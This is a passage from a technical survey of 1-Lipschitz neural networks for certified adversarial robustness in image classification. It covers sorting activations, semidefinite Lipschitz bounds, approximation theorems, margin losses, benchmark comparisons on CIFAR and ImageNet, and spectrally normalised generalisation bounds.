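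Large differences in these losses can correspond to small differences in certified robustness. When the correct class leads a single rival by a gap m, the cross-entropy is roughly e^(−m), so a loss 2.5 times smaller corresponds to a gap only 0.9 larger. At L = 100, this adds about 0.006 to the certified radius. If every image had the same gap, the radius would be about 0.57 for CPL at L = 10 and 0.13 for the cosine-sine network at L = 100. The tight targets, where CPL leads, therefore matter most for certification. Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target.

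Their other experiment trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder that reproduces a smooth surface of images exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so a limit of 1 is strict but possible to meet. The comparison includes principal component analysis (PCA), the best possible linear compression. The table shows the training error per pixel, in thousandths, for compression to 8, 32 or 128 numbers. MaxMin and FullSort are networks with normalised weights that sort their hidden values in pairs and all together, respectively.

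| Method | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| AOL | 38.85 | 20.18 | 5.11 |
| CPL | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| SLL | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| MaxMin | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.27 |
| FullSort | 37.87 | 17.26 | 6.59 |
| ReLU with penalty | 37.87 | 19.09 | 6.02 |
| Cosine-sine with penalty | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

Only the cosine-sine network clearly improved on PCA, by 12 to 24% across the five sizes tested, and it had the lowest test errors. Each result comes from a single training run. Each network's certified bound of 1 applies to a distance measure that the network learned. Converting to Euclidean distance can multiply the bound by a factor that the experiment did not limit.

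Kuang and colleagues also searched for the pairs of inputs that each autoencoder stretched most. For the cosine-sine networks, they found stretch factors of 0.52 to 0.76, compared with certified bounds of 0.97 to 0.99. The factors were 0.25 to 0.51 for ReLU networks with the same penalty and 0.11 to 0.39 for sandwich layers. A search can miss the worst pair, so these figures do not prove that any bound is loose, but they suggest that the new cosine-sine activation lets a network use more of the permitted Lipschitz constant on this task.

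### The absolute value

A network's output can also change more slowly than its Lipschitz bound allows because its layers cannot express a steeper function. In a two-class problem, let the score F be positive for one class and negative for the other. If F is 1-Lipschitz, |F(x)| is a certified radius, because the score cannot reach zero within a shorter distance. Brau and colleagues point out that this radius underestimates the distance to the decision boundary wherever F changes more slowly than the bound allows. They use the term signed distance classifier for one whose score equals that distance, with the sign indicating the class.

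Suppose one class consists of the numbers between −1 and 1 and the other of all other numbers. The ideal score is |x| − 1, the signed distance to the nearer boundary. A chain of ReLU layers cannot compute this score if every weight matrix has norm at most 1.

The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The slope of the network is a product of weight matrices and ReLU slopes, none of which can lengthen a vector, so the product can have size 1 only if no layer shortens the vector. A ReLU layer shortens it whenever it switches off a neuron whose input depends on x. So on any interval where the network's slope always has size 1, every such neuron in the first layer must stay active, and the layer acts as a linear map plus a constant. The same then holds for each later layer, so the whole network is a straight line on that interval and cannot match |x| on an interval around zero.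 With one hidden layer, the sizes of the slopes on the two sides add up to at most 1, as for the cosine network earlier, so the best symmetric result is |x|/2, which halves every certified radius.

The restriction comes from normalising each matrix separately, not from ReLU alone. LipSDP certifies a Lipschitz bound of 1 for |x| written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so sandwich networks can express |x|. A residual layer with one neuron can compute −|x|, as shown earlier.

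*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) introduced GroupSort to solve this problem for ordinary chains. Sorting only rearranges its inputs, so it preserves the length of every small change. MaxMin, which sorts pairs, gives |x| in three steps, each with norm 1:

1. Map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Sort the pair, which gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2).
3. Multiply the entries by −1/√2 and 1/√2 and add them, which gives |x|.

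The same paper shows that MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive under a spectral norm constraint on the weights. Rotating a pair of inputs by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back sorts the pair.

*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that sorting the pair (x, 0) gives ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x), so GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU. ReLU cannot replace GroupSort in the same way.

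### Matrix inequalities for sorting

To bring GroupSort into LipSDP, Pauli and colleagues replace the slope constraint with the two properties of sorting mentioned earlier. If p and q are the changes in a group's inputs and outputs, then ‖q‖² ≤ ‖p‖², and the entries of p and q have the same sum. Together these give

qᵀTq ≤ pᵀTp, with T = λI + γ11ᵀ,

where 11ᵀ is the matrix whose entries are all 1. The number λ must be non-negative, but γ can have either sign, because the terms it multiplies are equal on both sides. A layer with several groups has one such block for each group.

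For a network W₂φ(W₁x + b) with one hidden layer and sorting activation φ, the Lipschitz constant is at most L if

W₂ᵀW₂ ⪯ T and W₁ᵀTW₁ ⪯ L²I.

The first condition has the familiar form WᵀW ⪯ T, except that T is now block diagonal. The proof is that, for an input change d, the squared output change is at most qᵀTq, which is at most pᵀTp, which is at most L²‖d‖².

A small example shows what the sum constraint adds. Suppose a network feeds one input to two neurons, each with weight 1, sorts their outputs, and subtracts the second sorted value from the first. Changing the input shifts both values equally, so their difference never changes and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The product bound is 2. The inequality also gives a bound of 2 with γ = 0, but with λ = 2 and γ = −1 it gives exactly 0.

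Pauli and colleagues tested the method on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST without Lipschitz constraints. The table compares the method with rewriting MaxMin as a residual ReLU network. The lower bounds are the steepest slopes found at 200,000 random inputs.

| Network | Sampled lower bound | Constraints for sorting | Rewritten with ReLU | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
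| 5 layers, 64 units | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 layers, 32 units | 113 | 401 | 1,079 | 780 |
| 18 layers, 128 units | 536 | 24,271 | Not available | 74,167 |

For the smallest network, checking every possible ordering gave an upper bound of 22.02, and the new bound was within 3% of it. For the deepest network, the new bound was a third of the product bound but 45 times the sampled lower bound. Random sampling can miss the steepest places, so the true gap may be smaller. When every weight matrix preserves lengths and the activation is GroupSort, the bound of 1 is already tight and no semidefinite program is needed. The method is useful for networks trained without that restriction. Pauli and colleagues also give versions of the inequality for residual networks.

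### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

A type of network that can express |x| may still be unable to express other functions that the Lipschitz limit allows. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that ReLU residual networks with a single output can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

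Their residual layers are convex potential layers that may also take shorter steps. The proof rests on a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem from *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, which used it to prove the corresponding result for GroupSort networks. A collection of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it satisfies two conditions:

- The maximum and the minimum of any two functions in the collection also belong to it.
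- For any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the collection takes those values there.

Linear functions are enough to satisfy the two-point condition. A residual layer with one neuron can compute the maximum and minimum of two coordinates, as in the earlier MaxMin example.

Murari and colleagues also give a more concrete construction. Every continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces is a maximum of minima of linear functions with constants added. The network first computes all these linear functions side by side, then uses residual layers to take the minima and maxima two at a time. Each of these steps needs only one neuron. With one neuron, row-sum scaling has no slack and gives the same T as spectral scaling, so the construction also works with SLL.

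If the function has k linear pieces, each with slope 1, the map that computes them can have a norm as large as √k. The network is still 1-Lipschitz, but the product bound is then too large to prove it. In practice, designers give this map a norm of 1, and Murari and colleagues state that their theorem does not show whether networks built that way can still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

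They therefore propose another design, which is 1-Lipschitz by construction and needs a width of only d + 3 for inputs with d coordinates. The network carries a copy of the input through all its layers and computes the linear functions one at a time. The three extra numbers store the best value so far, the next candidate and a running maximum. Linear maps between the residual layers load each new candidate.

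These linear maps can increase Euclidean distances, so the proof instead measures distance as the largest of four changes: the change in each of the three extra numbers and the length of the change in the stored copy. No layer increases this distance, and the output is a weighted combination whose weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, although its individual layers need not be.

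For CIFAR-10 images, the required width is 3,075. The depth has no limit, and the construction uses about one layer per piece, so it could use an enormous number of layers for a complicated function of thousands of pixel values. The theorem also doesn't cover whether training would find the right weights.

### Several outputs

Most classifiers have one output per class, and the theory is less complete for them. Murari and colleagues prove that their first type of network can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. They leave open whether networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction can do the same.

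The proof for one output does not extend to several outputs, because the coordinatewise maximum of two 1-Lipschitz functions may not be 1-Lipschitz. For example, the functions x ↦ (x, 0) and x ↦ (0, x) are both 1-Lipschitz, but for positive x their maximum is (x, x), which stretches distances by a factor of √2.

For classification, using a separate network for each class would avoid this problem in principle. Let the score of each class be the signed distance to the edge of its region, positive inside and negative outside. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, so the theorem for single outputs covers it, and the cruder certified radius from earlier, half the gap between the top two scores, applies. At a point whose distance to the decision boundary is r, the correct class has score r and every other class has a score of at most −r, so half the gap is at least r. The certificate is therefore exact, and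 networks that approximate the scores closely give nearly exact certificates. The question remains open for the usual design, in which one network computes all the scores with shared layers.

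## Certified robustness measured on image classification

A 1-Lipschitz network can classify every training image correctly and still have certified radii close to zero, because the gap between its highest and second-highest scores can be small even when its layers can express a larger one. Researchers who train certified classifiers therefore change the loss as well as the layers, and some of the differences between published results come from the loss.

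### Training for larger gaps

Most of these losses build on cross-entropy, which is low when the softmax gives the correct class a probability close to 1. In the version that Brau and colleagues describe, the program first subtracts an offset m from the score of the correct class and divides all the scores by a temperature t. To reach a low loss, the network then has to give the correct class a lead of more than m. If there is one rival and the correct class leads it by M, the loss is

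t · ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

For small t, this is close to m − M when the lead is below m and close to zero when it is above. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a lead of m gives a certified radius of m/√2, so the offset sets the target radius for training. Araujo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.25 and an offset of (3/2)√2, or about 2.12, which corresponds to a radius of 1.5, although the largest radius at which they measured certified accuracy was 1.

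The offset also determines which images training concentrates on. For example, one image might have a lead of 0.2, roughly what a radius of 36/255 requires, and another a lead of 1.5. With an offset of 2.12, a small increase in the first lead lowers the loss by almost exactly the size of the increase, and the same increase in the second lowers it by 0.92 times that size. With an offset of 0.40, the two factors are 0.69 and 0.01, so training mostly increases the lead of the first, less secure image.

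A large offset therefore raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unperturbed images. When Araujo and colleagues doubled the offset from √2 to 2√2 for their largest SLL network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%. Certified accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.6% at radius 1 but changed by only about one point at radius 36/255. These networks came from the faulty SLL code, so only the direction of the changes is informative. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature also raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

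GloRo adds an artificial class instead of an offset. This class's score is the strongest rival's score plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the target radius and L is the network's current Lipschitz bound. An answer is certified at ε exactly when the winning class outscores the artificial one. If L = 1, ε = 36/255 and the strongest rival scores 0.40, the artificial class scores about 0.60, so a winning score of 0.62 would be certified but 0.55 would not. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the artificial one, so the network can reduce its loss by widening the gap between the winner and its rivals or by lowering L.

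Two later losses adapt more to individual images. EMMA, the loss used with Linear ResNet, adjusts each image's offset according to the currently closest rival class. BRONet, a network that Lai and colleagues published in 2025, uses a loss called logit annealing, which puts less weight on widening the gap for images where it is already comfortably above the target. This leaves more of the network's capacity for the other images.

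### The corrected SLL results

Araujo and colleagues built their largest networks from 120 convolutional and 15 dense SLL layers and trained them for 1,000 passes through the data. They first reported that SLL had higher certified accuracy than every earlier 1-Lipschitz design at every radius. Results from the corrected code no longer support this claim, but it remains in the paper's abstract. The table gives the corrected SLL figures for training with exponential scaling, next to those for the largest AOL and CPL networks. All accuracies are percentages.

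| Data set | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL XL | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | Not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 236 million | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
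| CIFAR-100 | AOL Large | 136 million | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CPL XL | 236 million | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 | Not reported |

On CIFAR-10, SLL is ahead of AOL only at the smallest radius, by 0.8 points, and AOL's lead grows to 3.1 points at radius 1. On CIFAR-100, SLL is ahead at all four radii. Part of that advantage may come from normalising the last layer, a separate technique that raises certified accuracy when there are many classes. Araujo and colleagues used it in their CIFAR-100 networks but do not say whether the AOL network also had a normalised last layer.

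Making SLL networks larger helped only a little. The smallest network, with 41 million parameters, certified 62.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255, two percentage points less than the largest.

On CIFAR-10, SLL and CPL have nearly the same certified accuracy at radius 36/255, but CPL has much higher clean accuracy and its certified accuracy falls far more as the radius grows. A smaller offset in the training loss produces the same pattern, so SLL's advantage at larger radii may come as much from the loss as from the scaling matrix.

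In the erratum, Araujo and colleagues repeated only the main CIFAR experiments, not the TinyImageNet tests, the attacks or the comparison of offsets. The fault does not affect one TinyImageNet result, the time needed to certify the whole validation set on four GPUs. SLL took 8 seconds, while a method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image took 41 minutes.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

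The share of images that a network classifies both correctly and robustly lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The latter is only an upper bound because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Under attack, the largest SLL network classified 70.3%, 65.4%, 60.2% and 39.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the four radii in the table. The corrected certified accuracies are about 5, 10, 13 and 19 points lower.

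These differences are approximate, because the attacked networks came from the faulty code and the certified ones from new training runs. It is also unclear which networks Araujo and colleagues attacked. Most of the differences they quote in their text match the certified figures for an offset of √2, not those for the offset of (3/2)√2 in their main table.

Some of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy must come from attacks that missed an existing adversarial example. The rest comes from the certificate, which underestimates the distance to the nearest misclassified input whenever the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows.

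This underestimate also explains why the gap widens with the radius. Suppose the true distance is always 1.5 times the certified radius. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, then leaves out the robust images with certified radii between 0.09 and 0.14. At radius 1 it leaves out those between 0.67 and 1, a range seven times as wide. Separating the two causes for a given image would require exact verification, which is too slow for networks of this size.

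### Seven layers with equal training time

Published figures usually come from different architectures, losses and training times. In 2024, Prach, Brau and colleagues removed most of these differences in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* by giving seven kinds of layer the same training time on one A100 graphics processor. They trained networks of four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 or 24 hours. For every combination of layer, size and data set, they tried 16 random choices of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy on held-out training images.

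Every network used the same convolutional architecture, MaxMin activations and a loss with temperature 0.25 and an offset of about 0.40. Prach and colleagues chose this offset to target twice the tested radius of 36/255, which was meant to help with generalisation. They also placed MaxMin after CPL and SLL layers, which already contain an activation, because it improved the results.

The table gives the percentage certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours for the best network size in each case. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes. BCOP builds an orthogonal convolution from several small orthogonal matrices.

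| Layer | Type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Orthogonal | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | Residual, one scale | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | Orthogonal | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | Not reported |
| SLL | Residual, weighted row sums | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | Linear, row sums | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | Orthogonal | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
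| Cayley | Orthogonal | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

CPL and SLL differ only in the scaling matrix T, so comparing them best shows the effect of diagonal scaling. CPL, which uses a single scale, did better than SLL, which uses weighted row sums, on all four data sets, by 1.5 to 4.4 points. A likely reason is that row sums ignore signs and so exclude some matrices of norm 1 that CPL can use. However, Prach and colleagues estimated CPL's spectral norm by power iteration, so CPL's certificates depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

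Orthogonal layers ranked both at the top and at the bottom, so orthogonality alone did not decide the ranking. Prach and colleagues suggest that initialization matters more. CPL, SLL and SOC contain a skip connection, and they generally did better than layers that cannot have one. AOL and LOT have no skip connection but start training as the identity map, and they did better than BCOP and Cayley, which have neither property. Prach and colleagues found no sign that layers that shrink distances, such as AOL and CPL, suffered from vanishing gradients. Slow layers completed fewer passes through the data but did not do worse as a result, since SOC and LOT were among the best.

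The computational demands differed more than the accuracies:

- **Training speed:** CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower.
- **Training memory:** BCOP, Cayley and LOT needed far more than the others as the networks grew. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB.
- **Speed after training:** AOL and BCOP ran as fast as ordinary convolutions. CPL and SLL apply two convolutions per layer, and SOC applies up to twelve.

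AOL and SLL trained about as fast as an ordinary convolution in small networks but more slowly in large ones. With c channels and a k × k kernel, computing the row sums for the scaling takes about c³k⁴ multiplications. Applying the convolution to b images of size s × s takes bs²c²k², so the ratio of scaling to convolution is about ck²/(bs²). With 256 images and a 3 × 3 kernel, this ratio is 0.2% in an early layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions. In a late layer with 1,024 channels and 4 × 4 positions, the scaling takes more than twice as much arithmetic as the convolution.

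Based on all the measurements, Prach and colleagues recommended CPL, or SOC when computing power is plentiful and AOL or BCOP when speed after training is crucial. They also reported that CPL is sensitive to its initial weights. One CPL network failed with numerical errors in the longer runs on CIFAR-100.

### Exactly orthogonal weights in later networks

The networks with the best published results since then do not use diagonal scaling. BRONet replaces it with

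I − 2W(WᵀW)^(-1)Wᵀ.

This is the residual layer of Theorem 1 without an activation and with the full matrix WᵀW in place of a diagonal T. It reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of W's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so all its singular values are 1. A residual layer with ReLU can expand distances if T is a full matrix, but this layer does not because the activation comes afterwards. BRONet applies the formula separately at each frequency, so it needs Fourier transforms even after training.

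*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops both the formula for the weights and the convolutions. The network starts with orthogonal square matrices and keeps them orthogonal during training. Each update multiplies a matrix by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Since exp(A) is orthogonal, the product is too.

Because A is small, the program can replace exp(A) with the first terms of its series, such as I + A + A²/2. This approximation always stretches vectors slightly, by at most about two parts in ten million when A is within the size limit Hu and colleagues set for using it. The errors would add up over many updates, so the program resets every singular value to 1 once per pass through the data. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

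To combine information from neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt moves a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and use circular padding. It states that such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. The theorem needs a condition on the image size, because the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) has three nonzero entries and still preserves every length for signals of three numbers. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the theorem is correct if the image is at least five pixels wide and high. Removing the shifts sharply lowered certified accuracy at 36/255, to 53.6%.

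The next table shows results, in percent, for training without generated images. LiResNet (Linear ResNet) estimates the norm of each block and penalises the product of these norms.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
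| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 21.8 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |

At a radius of 36/255, these networks are well ahead of AOL and SLL. At 108/255, the older layers lead on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracies of 49.0% for AOL and 47.1% for SLL. On CIFAR-100, SLL ties with the larger LipNeXt at 22.2%. Hu and colleagues point out that AOL's result comes with much lower clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy at smaller radii. The large offsets used to train SLL produce this kind of trade-off, so a ranking at a single radius is weak evidence of which layer is better.

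On TinyImageNet, the larger LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% at radius 36/255, while BRONet, with 75 million parameters, reached 29.0%. Hu and colleagues report these results in a table that uses the corrected SLL figures for CIFAR but the uncorrected ones for TinyImageNet.

Adding images from a generative model to the training data raised all the CIFAR results. Hu and colleagues reprint a comparison by Lai and colleagues of networks with different layers and 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with such images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 76.8% for SLL, 77.7% for Cayley and 78.3% for BRONet's layer. All seven methods in the comparison were within two points of each other, and Cayley, which came last on CIFAR-10 in the equal-time comparison, was ahead of SLL. The SLL network scored 12 points higher than the original SLL network, with about a third as many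 parameters. The rest of the design and the training data therefore mattered more than the choice of layer. LipNeXt reached 79.2% with 256 million parameters and 81.7% with 512 million.

Hu and colleagues prefer orthogonal weights because the product bound can be tight when every layer preserves distances. They add that AOL, CPL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training anyway. The usual objection to exact orthogonality is the extra computation, which their update rule limits to at most five matrix multiplications per step. LipNeXt can also train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which LiResNet occasionally overflowed, though low precision raises the rounding questions discussed earlier.

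Prach and Lampert argued for diagonal scaling on practical grounds. AOL needs no matrix inversion or orthogonalisation and works with almost any linear layer, optimiser or loss. They claimed only that its accuracy was on a par with most existing methods. AOL still has these practical advantages, but LipNeXt weakens the argument about training compute, at least for networks made of square matrices.

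### ImageNet and the size of the perturbations

For years, certified networks of this kind were limited mostly to images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes and larger photographs, Hu and colleagues report these results at 36/255, in percent:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
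| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, and that BRONet has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Generated images might also help LipNeXt on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues did not report that test.

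LipNeXt's advantage is larger at radius 1, where its certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the small LiResNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for this radius. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the network trained for radius 36/255. On a subset of 400 classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making a narrower version deeper than 64 layers brought no further gain.

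A fixed radius also allows a smaller average change per value on a larger image. A 224 × 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by less than a tenth of a step on the usual 255-step scale. A perturbation of length 1 changes each by about two thirds of a step.

All these certificates limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is a poor measure of many ordinary changes to a picture. Making every value of a CIFAR-10 image one step brighter moves the image by about 0.22, which is outside the standard radius of 0.14. On the larger image, the same barely visible change has a length of about 1.5. The networks may well handle such changes correctly, along with small rotations or shifts of the whole picture, but certificates at these radii do not guarantee it.

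## What the bounds say about generalisation

A network usually does better on the images it trained on than on new ones from the same source. This difference is called the generalisation gap. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a 1-Lipschitz network that certified 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images at radius 36/255 but only 62% of the test images, a gap of 31 percentage points. An ordinary network in the same experiments classified 100% of the training images and 94% of the test images correctly, a gap of only 6 points in clean accuracy.

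A Lipschitz bound may limit the generalisation gap. If a training image has a certified radius r, every image within r of it gets the same class, so the network cannot fit each training image as an isolated exception. The strength of this effect depends on the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. As with certified radii, the margin matters only relative to how fast the scores can change. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound is valid only if it corrects for the scale of the scores.

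Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. The raw margins looked similar in both cases. After they corrected the margins by dividing by a measure of the network's complexity, those for random labels were clearly smaller.

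### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Let the network have k weight matrices A₁, …, A_k, and let n now be the number of training examples. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖R ln(w)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

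The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms, and w is the largest layer width. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the training inputs. If every input has length B, this is B√n, so the main term shrinks like 1/√n. The spectral complexity R is

R = (∏ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖) · (Σ (rᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the i-th activation and rᵢ adds up the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ − Mᵢ. The reference matrix Mᵢ is any matrix fixed before training, such as zero or the identity.

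The first factor of R is the product bound, which is at most 1 if every layer is 1-Lipschitz. The generalisation bound still depends on the second factor, the input length and the margin.

The proof counts the networks that give meaningfully different outputs on the training data. To do this, it replaces each weight matrix with one from a finite list, called a cover, that gives nearly the same outputs. An error introduced in one layer is multiplied by at most the product of the later layers' Lipschitz constants, which is why the bound contains a product. In a 1-Lipschitz network these errors never grow, but the lists can still be long. The powers 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to make the total count as small as possible.

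The proof turns this count into a statement about errors by using a loss that is 1 for wrong answers and falls steadily to 0 as the margin rises to γ. This loss is never smaller than the classification error, so a limit on its generalisation gap also limits the error on new data. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) notes this for margin losses of this kind.

The theorem extends to certified accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a correct answer at radius ε when the margin exceeds √2·ε, so the first term must count training examples with margins up to √2·ε + γ, while the complexity term stays the same. For ε = 36/255 and γ = 0.20, training examples need margins above 0.40, which is the offset Prach and colleagues used in their equal-time comparison.

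### Ten orthogonal layers

In one example, a network has ten orthogonal layers of width 1,000, the training set has 50,000 examples, and the reference matrices are zero. Every row of every weight matrix has length 1, so each rᵢ is 1,000.

| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of the norms | 1 |
| Second factor of R, 10^(3/2) × 1,000 | 31,623 |
| ‖X‖/n | B/224 |
| Complexity term, before constants and logarithms | 141 × B/γ |

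An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. The complexity term here is far above 1 for any data. If training examples from two different classes both have margins of at least γ, the difference between those classes' scores changes by at least 2γ between them. That difference changes at a rate of at most √2, and the inputs are at most 2B apart, so γ ≤ √2·B. The complexity term is therefore at least 100. For a CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the length is about 28, and with a margin of 0.20 the term is about 20,000.

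Bartlett and colleagues describe their bound as independent of the number of layers and neurons, apart from logarithmic factors. For orthogonal layers, however, the bound depends on both numbers through the row lengths. A matrix of norm 1 can't have a row longer than 1, and every row of an orthogonal matrix has length exactly 1, so orthogonal matrices, which preserve signals well, have the largest possible second factor. The problem is worse for convolutions because the theorem uses the full matrix, which had 32,768 rows in the earlier example.

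Counting parameters gives a smaller value. The ten matrices contain 10 million weights, and a fine grid over these weights is a cover. B/γ enters the bound only through a logarithm. The resulting term is about √(10,000,000/50,000), or 14, again before constants and logarithms, so this bound is vacuous too.

A better reference matrix helps only if training hardly moves the weights. With Mᵢ = I and B/γ = 1, the complexity term falls to 1 when each rᵢ is about 7. The rows could then differ from the matching rows of the identity by only 0.007 on average.

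Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that any bound of this type must include the product of the norms. The lower bound does not contain the second factor, so it does not show how much of the 31,623 is necessary.

Even a vacuous bound can rank tasks by difficulty. "Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" reports larger normalised margins on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and margins on CIFAR-100 about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. But a test set is far more useful for a numerical guarantee. With 10,000 test images that nobody used to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one with 95% confidence, and the same margin applies to certified accuracy.

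### Residual layers

The theorem as stated does not cover SLL or CPL layers. It requires weight matrices that alternate with fixed activations, no biases, and activations that map zero to zero. An SLL layer does not fit because its input also bypasses the activation. Networks of AOL or orthogonal layers with MaxMin fit if their biases are zero. Linear ResNet also fits. Each of its blocks multiplies by I + K, so with I as the reference matrix, only K has to be measured.

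One can rewrite the layer x − 2Mσ(Mᵀx), where M has norm 1 and σ is ReLU, to fit the theorem. The first matrix stacks I on top of cMᵀ, for some positive c, so its output contains both x and cMᵀx. ReLU acts only on cMᵀx, and the second matrix combines the two parts with weights I and −(2/c)M. The norms of these matrices are √(1 + c²) and √(1 + 4/c²), and their product is smallest at c² = 2, where it equals 3. For ten layers, the first factor of R could therefore be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, instead of 1. The product of norms does not account for the cancellation between the skip connection and the correction that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz.

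The parameter-counting argument also applies to these layers. Without biases, replacing M by a matrix M′ of norm at most 1 changes the layer's output by at most 4‖M − M′‖‖x‖, and later 1-Lipschitz layers do not increase this change. But for networks of similar size, the resulting bound is about as vacuous as before.

### Using the Lipschitz property alone

A bound could also use only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so that it holds for networks of any size. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves that the lowest training loss any L-Lipschitz function can reach approaches the lowest possible test loss as the number of examples grows. Unconstrained networks have no such guarantee, because they can keep reducing the cross-entropy by increasing their Lipschitz constant without limit.

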